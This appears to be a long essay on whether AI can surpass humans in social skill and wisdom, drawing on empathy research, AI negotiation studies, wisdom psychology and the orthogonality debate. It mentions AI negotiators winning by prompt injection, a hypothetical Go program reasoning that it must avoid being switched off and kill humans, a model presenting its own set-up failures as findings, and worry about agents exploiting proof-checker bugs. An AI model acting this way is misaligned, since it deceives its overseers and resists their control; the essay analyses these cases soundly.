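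Some people think that no machine could be socially skilled in the full sense, however good its results, because social skill belongs to a shared life in which people need one another and can be hurt. We value a friend's sympathy partly because the friend gives something up to offer it, such as an evening or some sleep, or risks saying the wrong thing. The psychologist Desmond Ong, in the Association for Psychological Science's article, adds that empathy between people builds a relationship, so that someone you comfort now may help you later. A chatbot gives up nothing to answer you, and it won't need your help later. Other researchers in the article call what it offers "thin" empathy, in contrast with the "thick" empathy between people.

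The functional reply is that the effect on the person who needs comfort is what matters. *In praise of empathic AI* asks when machines' expressions of empathy help people, and sets aside whether the machines can really be empathic. If someone feels understood and copes better as a result, the machine's response has succeeded. On this view, anything that produces such effects has social skill, however it works inside.

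Both sides are partly right, because they are thinking of different jobs. Schaich Borg and Read argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different uses of empathic AI require different sets of abilities. A personal stake is essential in some relationships but a disadvantage in others. For example, a judge should not own shares in a company involved in the case, and the mediator in Yang and Nyarko's experiment would have been less useful if it had its own interest in the web address.

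The view that stakes are necessary also confuses a relationship with a skill. Perhaps a machine can't be your friend, because friends have to be able to lose something for each other. It could still be good at the things friends do, such as noticing that you have gone quiet. A retired diplomat who lives alone on an island still has social skill without having any relationships.

The objection is stronger for keeping trust. We trust some people partly because they have a lot to lose, and we learn that people are loyal when they sacrifice something to stay loyal. A machine that has never had to give anything up for anyone may be perfectly reliable, but its record doesn't contain this kind of evidence. Superior trustworthiness is therefore harder to demonstrate in a machine, but the idea still has meaning, since a machine could keep many awkward promises that most people would have broken.

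### Machines dealing only with machines

All these measures rely on humans, whether as the panel, the raters, or the people who change their minds. Machines increasingly deal with one another, and those interactions include no human response to use as a measure.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators bargained with one another about 120,000 times, over things like a chair, a flat and a job. The researchers scored them on the value they won for themselves, the value the two sides created together, how quickly they agreed, and the impression they left on the other negotiator.

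AI negotiators instructed to be warm reached agreement more often, which won them more points in the more complicated negotiations. When they did reach a deal, they got slightly worse terms, while dominant negotiators got better ones. These results roughly match what negotiation researchers already believed about people. The machines' impressions of one another also resembled human impressions, with a correlation of 0.54. But all of these negotiators ran on one language model, GPT-4o-mini, which had learned from human writing. They may have responded to warmth because people do, so the results don't tell us much about machines that learned to bargain without human examples.

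Some of their success had no clear human counterpart. One effective tactic was prompt injection, which means slipping text into a message so that the other machine treats it as an instruction. The nearest equivalent between people might be hypnosis, or a drug in someone's drink, and we wouldn't call either one social skill. We distinguish persuading people from tampering with them because we can usually tell giving someone a reason from interfering with their brain. The distinction is much less clear for a language model, because reasons and instructions both arrive as text in the same message. The ordinary idea of influence may not settle whether prompt injection is persuasion or tampering.

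The concept of cooperation is easier to apply to machines that surpass humans. If we know what each machine wants, we can often calculate the best result they could reach together, as *Strategic Tradeoffs* does for its bargaining game. Two machines that come closer to that result than any pair of humans would are better at cooperating in that game, whether or not a human would find them charming. The best possible deal is the maximum on this scale, but it doesn't depend on a panel's judgment.

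Machines that cooperate with each other better than people do may not have greater social skill. People need tact, reassurance and a good reputation largely because they can't directly observe what others think or intend. Two machines that could inspect each other's code and verify each other's plans would need these things much less. They might cooperate better than any two people ever have and still be unable to tell when somebody wants to be left alone.

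## What it would mean to be wiser than any human

A person can be clever and well informed but still foolish. Imagine a lawyer who knows every relevant statute, argues brilliantly, and spends six years and most of an inheritance suing his sister over a piano. A higher IQ or more knowledge of case law might have helped him win, but neither would necessarily have led him to drop the lawsuit. He lacks wisdom, and Bostrom's 1998 definition requires a superintelligence to have far more of it than any human.

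Aristotle already had words for most of these differences. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act, and theoretical wisdom is knowledge of the deepest truths. Aristotle mentions that people called the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras wise only in the theoretical sense, because they knew astonishing things but seemed not to know what was good for them. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, so whether it is admirable or villainous depends on the goal. A practically wise person is clever but also has the right goals, which in Aristotle's view takes a good character. Practical wisdom also takes experience with particular cases, which is why he thought the young could excel at geometry but not yet be practically wise.

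Aristotle thought that wisdom includes good ends and grows out of experience of life. Both claims matter for machines, and modern psychologists disagree about both. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) look for what the psychological theories have in common. Johnson and colleagues compared seven of these theories in an earlier draft.

The Berlin Wisdom Model treats wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. The expert knows a lot about people, knows how to deal with life's problems, pays attention to context, allows for differences in values, and copes with uncertainty. None of these five qualities obviously requires good aims. An adviser who showed a factory owner how to strip the pension fund without provoking a strike might have them all. Robert Sternberg's balance theory excludes that adviser, because it defines wisdom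 as using knowledge and skill for the common good. In his theory, a wise person balances their own interests against those of other people and society, over both the short and the long term. The Common Wisdom Model, an attempt at a consensus, requires both moral grounding and sound *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking.

Other models define wisdom partly by personal history or feelings. In the MORE model, people become wise by reflecting on what has happened to them, and the Three-Dimensional Model includes sympathy and compassion among the traits of a wise person. A machine with no past and no feelings would rate poorly under these models, however good its advice was.

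### Problems that calculation can't settle

According to Johnson and colleagues, wisdom is for *intractable* problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation can't solve. If every problem had a correct answer and came with the information needed to find it, people would only have to calculate. The kinds of intractability in this table come from Johnson and colleagues, but the examples and the last column do not.

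| Kind of problem | Why calculation fails | Example | Would a more powerful mind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values in conflict share no common scale | A career abroad or a sick father at home | Not by itself |
| Transformative | The choice changes what the chooser wants | Having a child | Only partly |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them non-arbitrary probabilities | The effects of a new technology over fifty years | Partly |
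| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start have huge effects later | The weather on a wedding day next year | A little |
| Non-stationary | The underlying process keeps changing | Training for a trade whose tools change every year | Partly |
| Out of distribution | The case is far from anything in one's experience | A patient with a baffling set of symptoms | Often |
| Computationally explosive | The best answer would take an impossible amount of computing | Planning deliveries to a thousand addresses | Often |

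Whether a problem is intractable therefore depends partly on who is trying to solve it. A chess player needs judgement in an endgame with six pieces on the board, but a computer can look up the perfect move in a table. On this account, the computer needs less wisdom about endgames than the player, rather than having more. A superintelligence might similarly solve by calculation many problems for which we need wisdom, and surpass us there by being more intelligent. Its wisdom would show mainly in problems that remain intractable even with its greater power, especially those about conflicting or changing values.

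People use strategies at two levels for intractable problems. *Object-level strategies* produce a possible answer. Many are heuristics, which are rules of thumb that use little of the available information, such as "put family first". Others are narratives, in which people use causes and comparisons to work out how a situation may unfold, and formal procedures, such as a doctor's method for scoring a patient's risk.

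These strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do, though both are good advice. A wise person also needs *metacognitive strategies*, which manage the object-level ones by finding the information they require, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking that the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Willa, who tells her quarrelling children to compromise over money for the sake of their relationship. This is usually sound advice, but she would have to reconsider if she noticed one child exploiting the other.

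Johnson and colleagues think that wisdom depends especially on *perspectival metacognition*, which means monitoring one's own thinking by being humble, attending to context and weighing several viewpoints. Checking a long division is also metacognition, but it doesn't require weighing viewpoints. They illustrate perspectival metacognition with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist whose patient has symptoms she doesn't understand. She recognises this, which is intellectual humility. She consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, which is perspective seeking. She then considers whether something unusual about this patient limits how far the colleague's expertise applies, which is context adaptability. Finally, she accepts the colleague's view, which is epistemic deference. Perspectival metacognition also includes imagining different ways that events could unfold and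 reconciling people's conflicting interests, though Daphne needs neither here.

### Scoring wisdom without an answer key

Johnson and colleagues consider current AI systems particularly weak at perspectival metacognition. Language models, for instance, often make up answers instead of admitting ignorance. To measure improvement, they suggest starting from the tasks psychologists use to study wise reasoning in people. The machine would read a detailed dilemma and write about what should happen next. Human raters, or other models if their scores converged, would score the reasoning against preset criteria.

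The dilemmas would have to be new, because the published ones are in the models' training data. Some should concern the machine's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Johnson and colleagues want raters to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome, since a system could copy a wise person's decisions without being wise. They also think that no test can replace real-world experience with such machines, and that people should therefore introduce them slowly.

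Criteria like these reward recognisable signs of wisdom, which a machine can learn to produce without being wise. For example, it can learn to write "I may be wrong, and your brother may see this differently". Raters could also penalise a response for wisdom that the criteria don't cover, much as consensus-scored tests penalise anyone who understands people better than the panel. Suppose someone sends a long, balanced account of whether to leave a violent partner, and the wisest reply is "Leave tonight, and here is how." That reply might score poorly because it doesn't sound humble or balance different viewpoints.

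When values are incommensurable, there may be no correct answer for raters to look for. Suppose someone must choose between a career abroad and caring for a sick father at home. If the two options were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary would settle the choice in favour of going, but for most people it wouldn't. Philosophers often conclude that in such cases neither option is better and the two aren't equal either. If so, two advisers can reasonably recommend different options, and the difference doesn't make either of them wiser.

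There can still be wrong answers, such as leaving without telling the father. So "wiser" could mean *making fewer large errors over time*. This measures outcomes, and it needs no common scale of values because some results are terrible by almost anyone's. Small differences in error rates also add up. Suppose one adviser's recommendations end in ruin once in fifty and another's once in a thousand. Someone who follows a hundred independent recommendations has a 13 per cent chance of escaping ruin with the worse adviser (0.98¹⁰⁰) and a 90 per cent chance with the better one (0.999¹⁰⁰).

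On this measure, a machine could be much wiser than any human. Johnson and colleagues point out that most people are sometimes wise and sometimes foolish. A machine that was always as wise as a sensible person on a good day would surpass every human over a lifetime, even if no single piece of its advice were beyond us.

But an adviser could avoid most disasters by telling everyone to stay at home. To rule this out, we would have to count a wasted life as a large error, and people disagree about which lives are wasted. Outcomes also depend on luck and can take a long time to appear. It may take twenty years to see the results of advice about raising a child, and nobody ever sees how the child would have turned out with a different upbringing.

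Perhaps, then, a wiser mind is one that handles perspectives better. A planner who forgets about the tenants when redesigning a housing estate is less wise than one who remembers them, whatever the right design is. A machine could consider perspectives on a much larger scale than people can, since it could read letters from forty thousand residents when a councillor has time for forty. It might also think differently from us. Johnson and colleagues note that human metacognition serves largely to save scarce mental effort, so a machine with more computing power might rationally put far more effort into each decision. They also note that machine wisdom might resemble ours, because computing costs money and because information is usually incomplete, which makes rules of thumb useful to machines as well as people.

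Reading forty thousand letters doesn't settle how much each should count, though, and someone can be very good at handling different perspectives but use that skill for a bad purpose. Ron, another of Johnson and colleagues' examples of wisdom, is a political consultant who imagines that his client has lost the election and works out what might have gone wrong. This exercise would help a corrupt client as much as an honest one.

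That suggests a wiser mind must also have better goals. Johnson and colleagues accept that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom and that most models include concern for others. They suggest one possible reason: among people who deal with each other repeatedly, or who care about their reputations, serving the common good may be the most effective way to cope with life's difficulties, even for someone selfish. This is plausible for villagers, but it gets weaker as one party becomes more powerful. A machine that no longer needed anything from us would have little to gain from our good opinion, so its concern for us would need another source.

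### Advice, dilemmas and research

The available studies test parts of wisdom, mostly by asking people to judge a machine's advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Each post had four replies: the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters, who didn't know where the replies came from, worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they may not technically be.

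Raters ranked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above even the most popular human comment, and the gap widened when they imagined the person following the advice for several months. GPT-4o got slightly better ratings than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every quality, although raters found it a little more eager to please. The two models ranked about equally overall. If skill at giving advice depended only on general ability, we would expect GPT-5 to have won clearly.

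In a second study, a language model revised replies to 25 of the posts, and 49 raters judged the results. Top Reddit comments that the model revised on its own were rated best overall, while GPT-4o's revised replies were rated best for long-term benefit. Reddit comments that the model revised using the experts' suggestions came last on both measures. Length may explain part of this. The model expanded the human comments from an average of 113 words to 317 on its own, but kept them to about 120 with the experts' suggestions. The raters may have preferred thorough replies, which aren't always wise. Nobody in either study followed the advice, so the 210 raters were predicting its benefits. Like the raters of empathy, they also judged only single replies.

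People also rate moral advice from machines highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings show what people find convincing. They would show who gives better moral advice only if the raters could tell which advice was better, and people presumably read advice columns partly because they can't always judge moral questions themselves.

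*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) gives a reason for caution. The researchers repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed one of these arguments to each of 767 Americans facing a dilemma of this kind. Participants' judgements shifted towards the side they had read, yet 80 per cent said that they had not been influenced. Later models may be more consistent. But inconsistency is a subtler fault here than in arithmetic, because if the values are incommensurable, either choice may be reasonable. The fault lies in arguing firmly for one choice to one person and for the opposite choice to another, when a wise adviser would have told both that the question was open.

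Research offers a different kind of evidence because it calls for judgement but its results are easier to check. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones that involve judgement.

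GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that resembles the failures Johnson and colleagues describe. In an experiment on other models, it limited the length of their output so severely that 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careful researcher who saw so many blank results would first suspect the set-up. Wise metacognition is supposed to provide this kind of check on outcomes.

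Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a further round from November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?: Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, found a similar shortfall when they asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains.

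These results concern judgement about research rather than wisdom about life, and Epoch's staff decided what counted as good work. Still, two models with about the same general score differed by 17 points, which makes it hard to believe that judgement simply improves with general ability. The weakness may not last, since the best score rose from 65 to 82 per cent in a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

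### Does wisdom need a human life?

Some people would say that no amount of improvement of this kind could make a machine wise, because wisdom comes from living a human life. People learn what matters by losing parents, depending on others when they are ill, and knowing that they will die. A twenty-year-old can sincerely say that time with one's parents is precious, but the words mean something different coming from someone who has buried both parents. On this view, a machine that says them is in an even weaker position than the twenty-year-old, because it has no parents to lose.

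The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience gives this view some support. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people what the experience is like in a way that no description can, and may also change what they want. If wisdom includes knowing what such experiences are like, a mind that has never had them lacks part of wisdom, even if it has read many accounts of them.

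We don't usually require wise advisers to have been through everything they advise on. A childless aunt can give excellent advice about children, and an oncologist needn't have had cancer. Each human lives only one life, whereas a language model learns from accounts of millions, including many that people came to regret. Experience also doesn't reliably produce wisdom, since many people lose a parent without becoming any wiser.

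The disagreement is partly about whether a human life is a way of *getting* wisdom or a part of *being* wise. Imagine a woman who wakes up at fifty with detailed but false memories of an ordinary life. She has never really lost anyone, but she grieves for her imaginary father and gives thoughtful advice to people who have lost theirs. If we had called her wise, it would be strange to take that back after learning where her memories came from. So wisdom doesn't seem to require an actual history of loss. But she does feel grief, and the case doesn't show that someone who had never felt anything like it could be equally wise.

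Feelings seem to contribute to wisdom in at least two ways. They help people recognise how much something matters to others, and they move people to act on it. A machine might get the same information from other sources, as a colour-blind electrician can identify wires with an instrument. It is much harder to say whether a machine could care in any sense, but an adviser with no stake in how long anyone lives might lack the urgency that makes a good friend call a second time. However, mortality has probably made as many people greedy as wise, and such an adviser might also be free of the envy and fear that distort human advice.

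Human experience also doesn't cover every kind of life. A machine might have copies of itself, lose its memory at the end of each conversation, or run for ten thousand years. Deciding well about such things could take practical wisdom that no human has needed to develop, and a person advising the machine would lack the relevant experience. So a machine could be wiser than us about its own life without being wiser about ours.

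### Wisdom and the choice of goals

If wisdom includes having good ends, it conflicts with an idea that many people use to explain why superintelligence could be dangerous. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent and want only to make as many paperclips as possible. In this thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill in finding means to ends, which Aristotle would have called cleverness.

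Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who warn of human extinction combine this idea of intelligence with another one. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans couldn't control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

So superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction.

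Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means *general* intelligence in premise 1 (a mind like ours but more capable in virtually all domains) and *instrumental* intelligence in premise 2. The argument is then invalid, because the word changes meaning between the premises.

One could repair the argument by using the general sense of intelligence in both premises. But people can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, so a mind that greatly exceeds us in every domain should be able to as well, which makes premise 2 doubtful. One could instead use the instrumental sense in both premises, but then it is unclear why the machine would be so dangerous. A program that only optimises its chess moves has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the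 game, such as its power supply and its opponents' psychology. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine that could do this should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth it. An adult playing against a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and so let the child win.

Müller and Cannon make the same point with a list of thoughts that a superintelligent Go program might have. People who fear such machines assume that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet they apparently assume that it could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary.

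In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the line isn't arbitrary. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, and expects that it sometimes would. But to decide whether a different goal would be better, he argues, it needs a standard of "better", and the only one it has is its present goal. If a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always carry on as before.

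Häggström allows exceptions. Suppose an even more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, the more powerful AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser will accept and rewrite its own goal because that leads to more paperclips than refusing.

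Häggström responds to the thoughts on the list by distinguishing the ability to *consider* a claim from the ability to *conclude* that it is true. Intelligent people are less likely than others to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, and this isn't a limitation. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", then the claim that some things are more important than winning at Go is false, and a superintelligent program would conclude that it is false.

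Müller and Cannon's best example supports Häggström more than it supports them. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to a commander who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may even decide to lose a battle to win the war. The commander needs a broader mind than the soldier, but never stops trying to win the war. A machine could be just as flexible about everything except its final goal, and that would be enough to make it dangerous.

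Häggström's explanation of why humans change their goals is less convincing. He suggests that our flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what our final goals are, if we even have any. That fits someone who joins three religions in a year, but it doesn't fit the lawyer with the piano very well if he one day looks at his sister across the courtroom and no longer wants to beat her. It seems at least as natural to say that he used to want the wrong thing as to say that he had a hidden final goal all along and has now found a better means to it. Most people would call the change wise.

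Whether the orthogonality thesis holds for a superintelligence with general wisdom therefore depends on what wisdom covers. If wisdom is only skill in handling perspectives, the thesis may still hold, since Ron's skill can serve any client. If being wise also requires good ends, the thesis is false of wisdom by definition. That definition wouldn't make any machine safer, because the paperclip maximiser could still turn the world into paperclips even though it would not count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's 1998 sense. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

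Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good, and they suggest that wise AI might be too. This would be more reassuring if skilful thinking caused that orientation, but the evidence is a correlation among humans, who nearly all start with some concern for others and need other people's cooperation. The correlation may hold as poorly for machines as the one between remembering digits and general intelligence does.

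Häggström says that sufficient intelligence would guarantee moral behavior only if an objectively true morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it compelled the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls the combination a "tall order" but doesn't rule it out. Häggström also admits that the reply to Müller and Cannon is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of any kind, which would be false if all three claims were true.

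We might not like what a machine wiser than us would do. Bostrom (2014) considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would try to rearrange matter into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very unlikely to be that form. If this morality were true, the machine would have better ends than ours, and by that standard it would be wiser than the people trying to stop it.

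## Whether the less wise can recognise the wiser

If a machine wiser than every human existed, people would have to tell it apart from machines that only sound wise, despite being less wise themselves. This is a case of the *recognition problem*, which is how someone with less expertise or wisdom can tell who has more.

The problem is an old one. In Plato's *Charmides*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated into English in 1927, Socrates and Critias discuss the idea that temperance is knowing what one knows and what one doesn't. Rulers with this knowledge would find out who understood each subject and leave it to them, so the whole city could live without error. Socrates objects that such rulers couldn't even pick out a doctor. We can set out the argument like this:

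1. To tell a true doctor from a false one, one has to examine what they say and do about health and disease, and find out whether their words are true and their treatments right.
2. Only someone with medical knowledge can do that.

So only a doctor can tell a true doctor from a false one.

If we apply the argument to knowing how to live instead of medicine, it implies that only wise people can recognise who is wise, and that no human could recognise that a machine was much wiser than all of us.

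Premise 1 is fairly strong. A patient can rely on a doctor's diploma instead of testing the doctor's knowledge, but the diploma is worth something only because someone who knew medicine examined the doctor. Premise 2 is weaker. Before an operation, perhaps only a doctor can say whether it is the right treatment, but afterwards the patient knows whether the pain has stopped. This doesn't prove much in a single case, because pain often stops by itself. Still, people without medical training can compare how many treated and untreated patients survive.

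The version about wisdom has a further weakness, because nearly everyone has some wisdom, whereas the judge Socrates imagines knows no medicine at all. Someone who has spent a week drafting angry letters to her brother about a house might never think of ringing him on his birthday and not mentioning it, but she may see at once that this is good advice. We probably recognise good advice best when the adviser is only a little wiser than we are. When an adviser's view conflicts with our own firm judgement, we are likely to hold that against the adviser.

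### Five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) takes up Plato's problem in *Experts* and asks how a novice can reasonably trust one supposed expert over another without becoming an expert. He distinguishes having a reputation as an expert from being one, which requires many true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. The novice may have five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the expert is a machine wiser than every human.

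Novices often can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because they can't tell whether the premises are true. They can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters give them too. The warning applies even more to machines. In the persuasion experiments of 2026, the AI replied almost instantly, and its false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as its true ones, so a machine like that could win arguments with us whether or not it was right. Listeners might learn more from a debate between two equally able machines, though both could make the same mistake.

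Agreement among experts helps only if they are at least partly independent, which Goldman shows with some probability theory. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. The strength of this evidence is the chance that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that both would believe it if it were false. Writing X for "X believes H" and Y for "Y believes H", this equals

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

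Suppose two experts, X and Y, each believe a hypothesis H 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. X's belief in H then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which should move a novice from even odds to 80 per cent confidence. If Y reached the same view independently, the combined ratio is 16, and the novice should be 94 per cent confident. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement leaves the ratio at 4. The same is true if Y copies X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as Y is as likely to copy X's mistakes as X's correct beliefs.

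A thousand copies of one AI model, like a thousand disciples of one teacher, don't give independent judgments. Models from different companies are more independent, but they learn from much the same text. Human experts are more independent still, but they aren't the machine's peers. If the machine is wiser than they are, they may well disagree with it in the cases where its extra wisdom matters. Their agreement in other cases shows only that it is about as wise as they are.

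Credentials have the same limit. Examiners certify that people have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental, so a panel of senior judges could certify that a machine is fit to be a judge, but could hardly certify that it is far better than they are. A machine that people already trust could vouch for a stronger one. Goldman allows for similar chains among humans, in which novices confirm a few experts by their results and those experts vouch for others. But chains become less reliable as they get longer. If each of ten recommendations has an independent 95 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

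A novice can notice an expert's conflict of interest without being the expert's peer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of reports on research funded by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those on research funded by drug companies. A machine has no financial interests of its own, but its developer may earn more if users keep coming back, and any bias from training will be in every copy of the model. Evidence about conflicts of interest is mainly useful for lowering trust, since an unbiased machine could still give foolish advice.

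Track records remain the most useful evidence, and Goldman thinks they may be the novice's best evidence anyway. A claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. In 2000, only astronomers could tell whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will know. If someone repeatedly gets such claims right, a novice can conclude that they know something, even without learning how they know it. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers. The chance of guessing the one right medicine out of ten thousand, five times in a row, is one in 10²⁰.

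None of this requires the expert to have human peers. But someone has to decide which results to count and how to compare them. A surgeon who accepts only easy patients will have better survival figures than one who takes desperate cases, and it takes some medical knowledge to tell the easy cases from the desperate ones. Premise 2 of Plato's argument is therefore partly right even here.

### Knowing who will win without knowing how

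A good track record lets people expect further successes from an expert whose methods they don't understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses how this is possible in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose that Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to foresee either player's moves, and would guess the same next move whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because he can predict from it that the game will end in a position that is a win for Kasparov. A vast number of other positions would show that the prediction was wrong.

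Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict a single turn. You would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of the city and had to take a completely different route.

To make this prediction, you have to believe that the friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city. The prediction about Kasparov also depends on his wanting to win. If someone had paid him to lose, his skill would make a loss to Mr G more likely. So even if we know that a machine is very capable, we can't predict that we will like the results unless we also know what it is trying to achieve.

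We also need to agree on what counts as success. The rules of chess define a win, and it is easy to tell whether a driver has taken you to the airport. But suppose a friend offers to drive you "wherever you really ought to go". You might end up at the airport, at your mother's house, or back at home. No destination would clearly show that the friend had failed, so you can no longer use your confidence in the friend's driving to predict where you will be.

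With much advice about life, people can agree on the results and still disagree about who gave the better advice. Suppose two marriage counsellors have each seen a hundred couples. Eighty of the first counsellor's couples stayed together, but half of those are miserable. Fifty of the second counsellor's couples stayed together, all of them happily, and the rest parted on good terms. Someone who thinks a counsellor's job is to save marriages will prefer the first, while someone who cares more about happiness will prefer the second.

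### A proof that few could follow

People can confirm mathematical achievements they can't follow because mathematics has an unusually clear standard of success. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than an ordinary paper. That is probably more than people have ever written in that language by hand.

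The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof is correct. The people who checked it did not have to understand how it works. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that checking a formal proof means going through it exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that people use a computer.

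The volunteers confirmed that the hypothesis as written in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by it, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly that hypothesis, and that several separate checking programs accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results of many of these checks. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

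Using several checkers made sense because if one has a bug, the others probably don't have the same one. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people had begun to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a checker instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being told to, but had just created a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. That checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

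Understanding took longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary mathematics, but the version of 22 November relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of one essential estimate. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), expects reaching "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The rules for its million-dollar prize require a solution to be broadly accepted as well as correct.

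The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been working on a proof, without AI. His 900-page draft became public within hours of Alpöge's, and Williams reports that mathematicians were still working through it four days later. People could therefore be sure of Alpöge's proof sooner, even though only Masullo's was readable.

Some of what made the original proof hard to follow was bad writing, so its unreadability should not be treated as a sign of superior thought. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted that he had let the proof grow so long partly because he finds big numbers funny, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original.

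The case is a clear counterexample to premise 2 of the *Charmides* argument, at least for mathematics. Someone who reran the checks at home didn't need to be able to find the proof, or even to follow it. Mathematical knowledge was still essential for one job, making sure that the Lean code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example of how this can go wrong:

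for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

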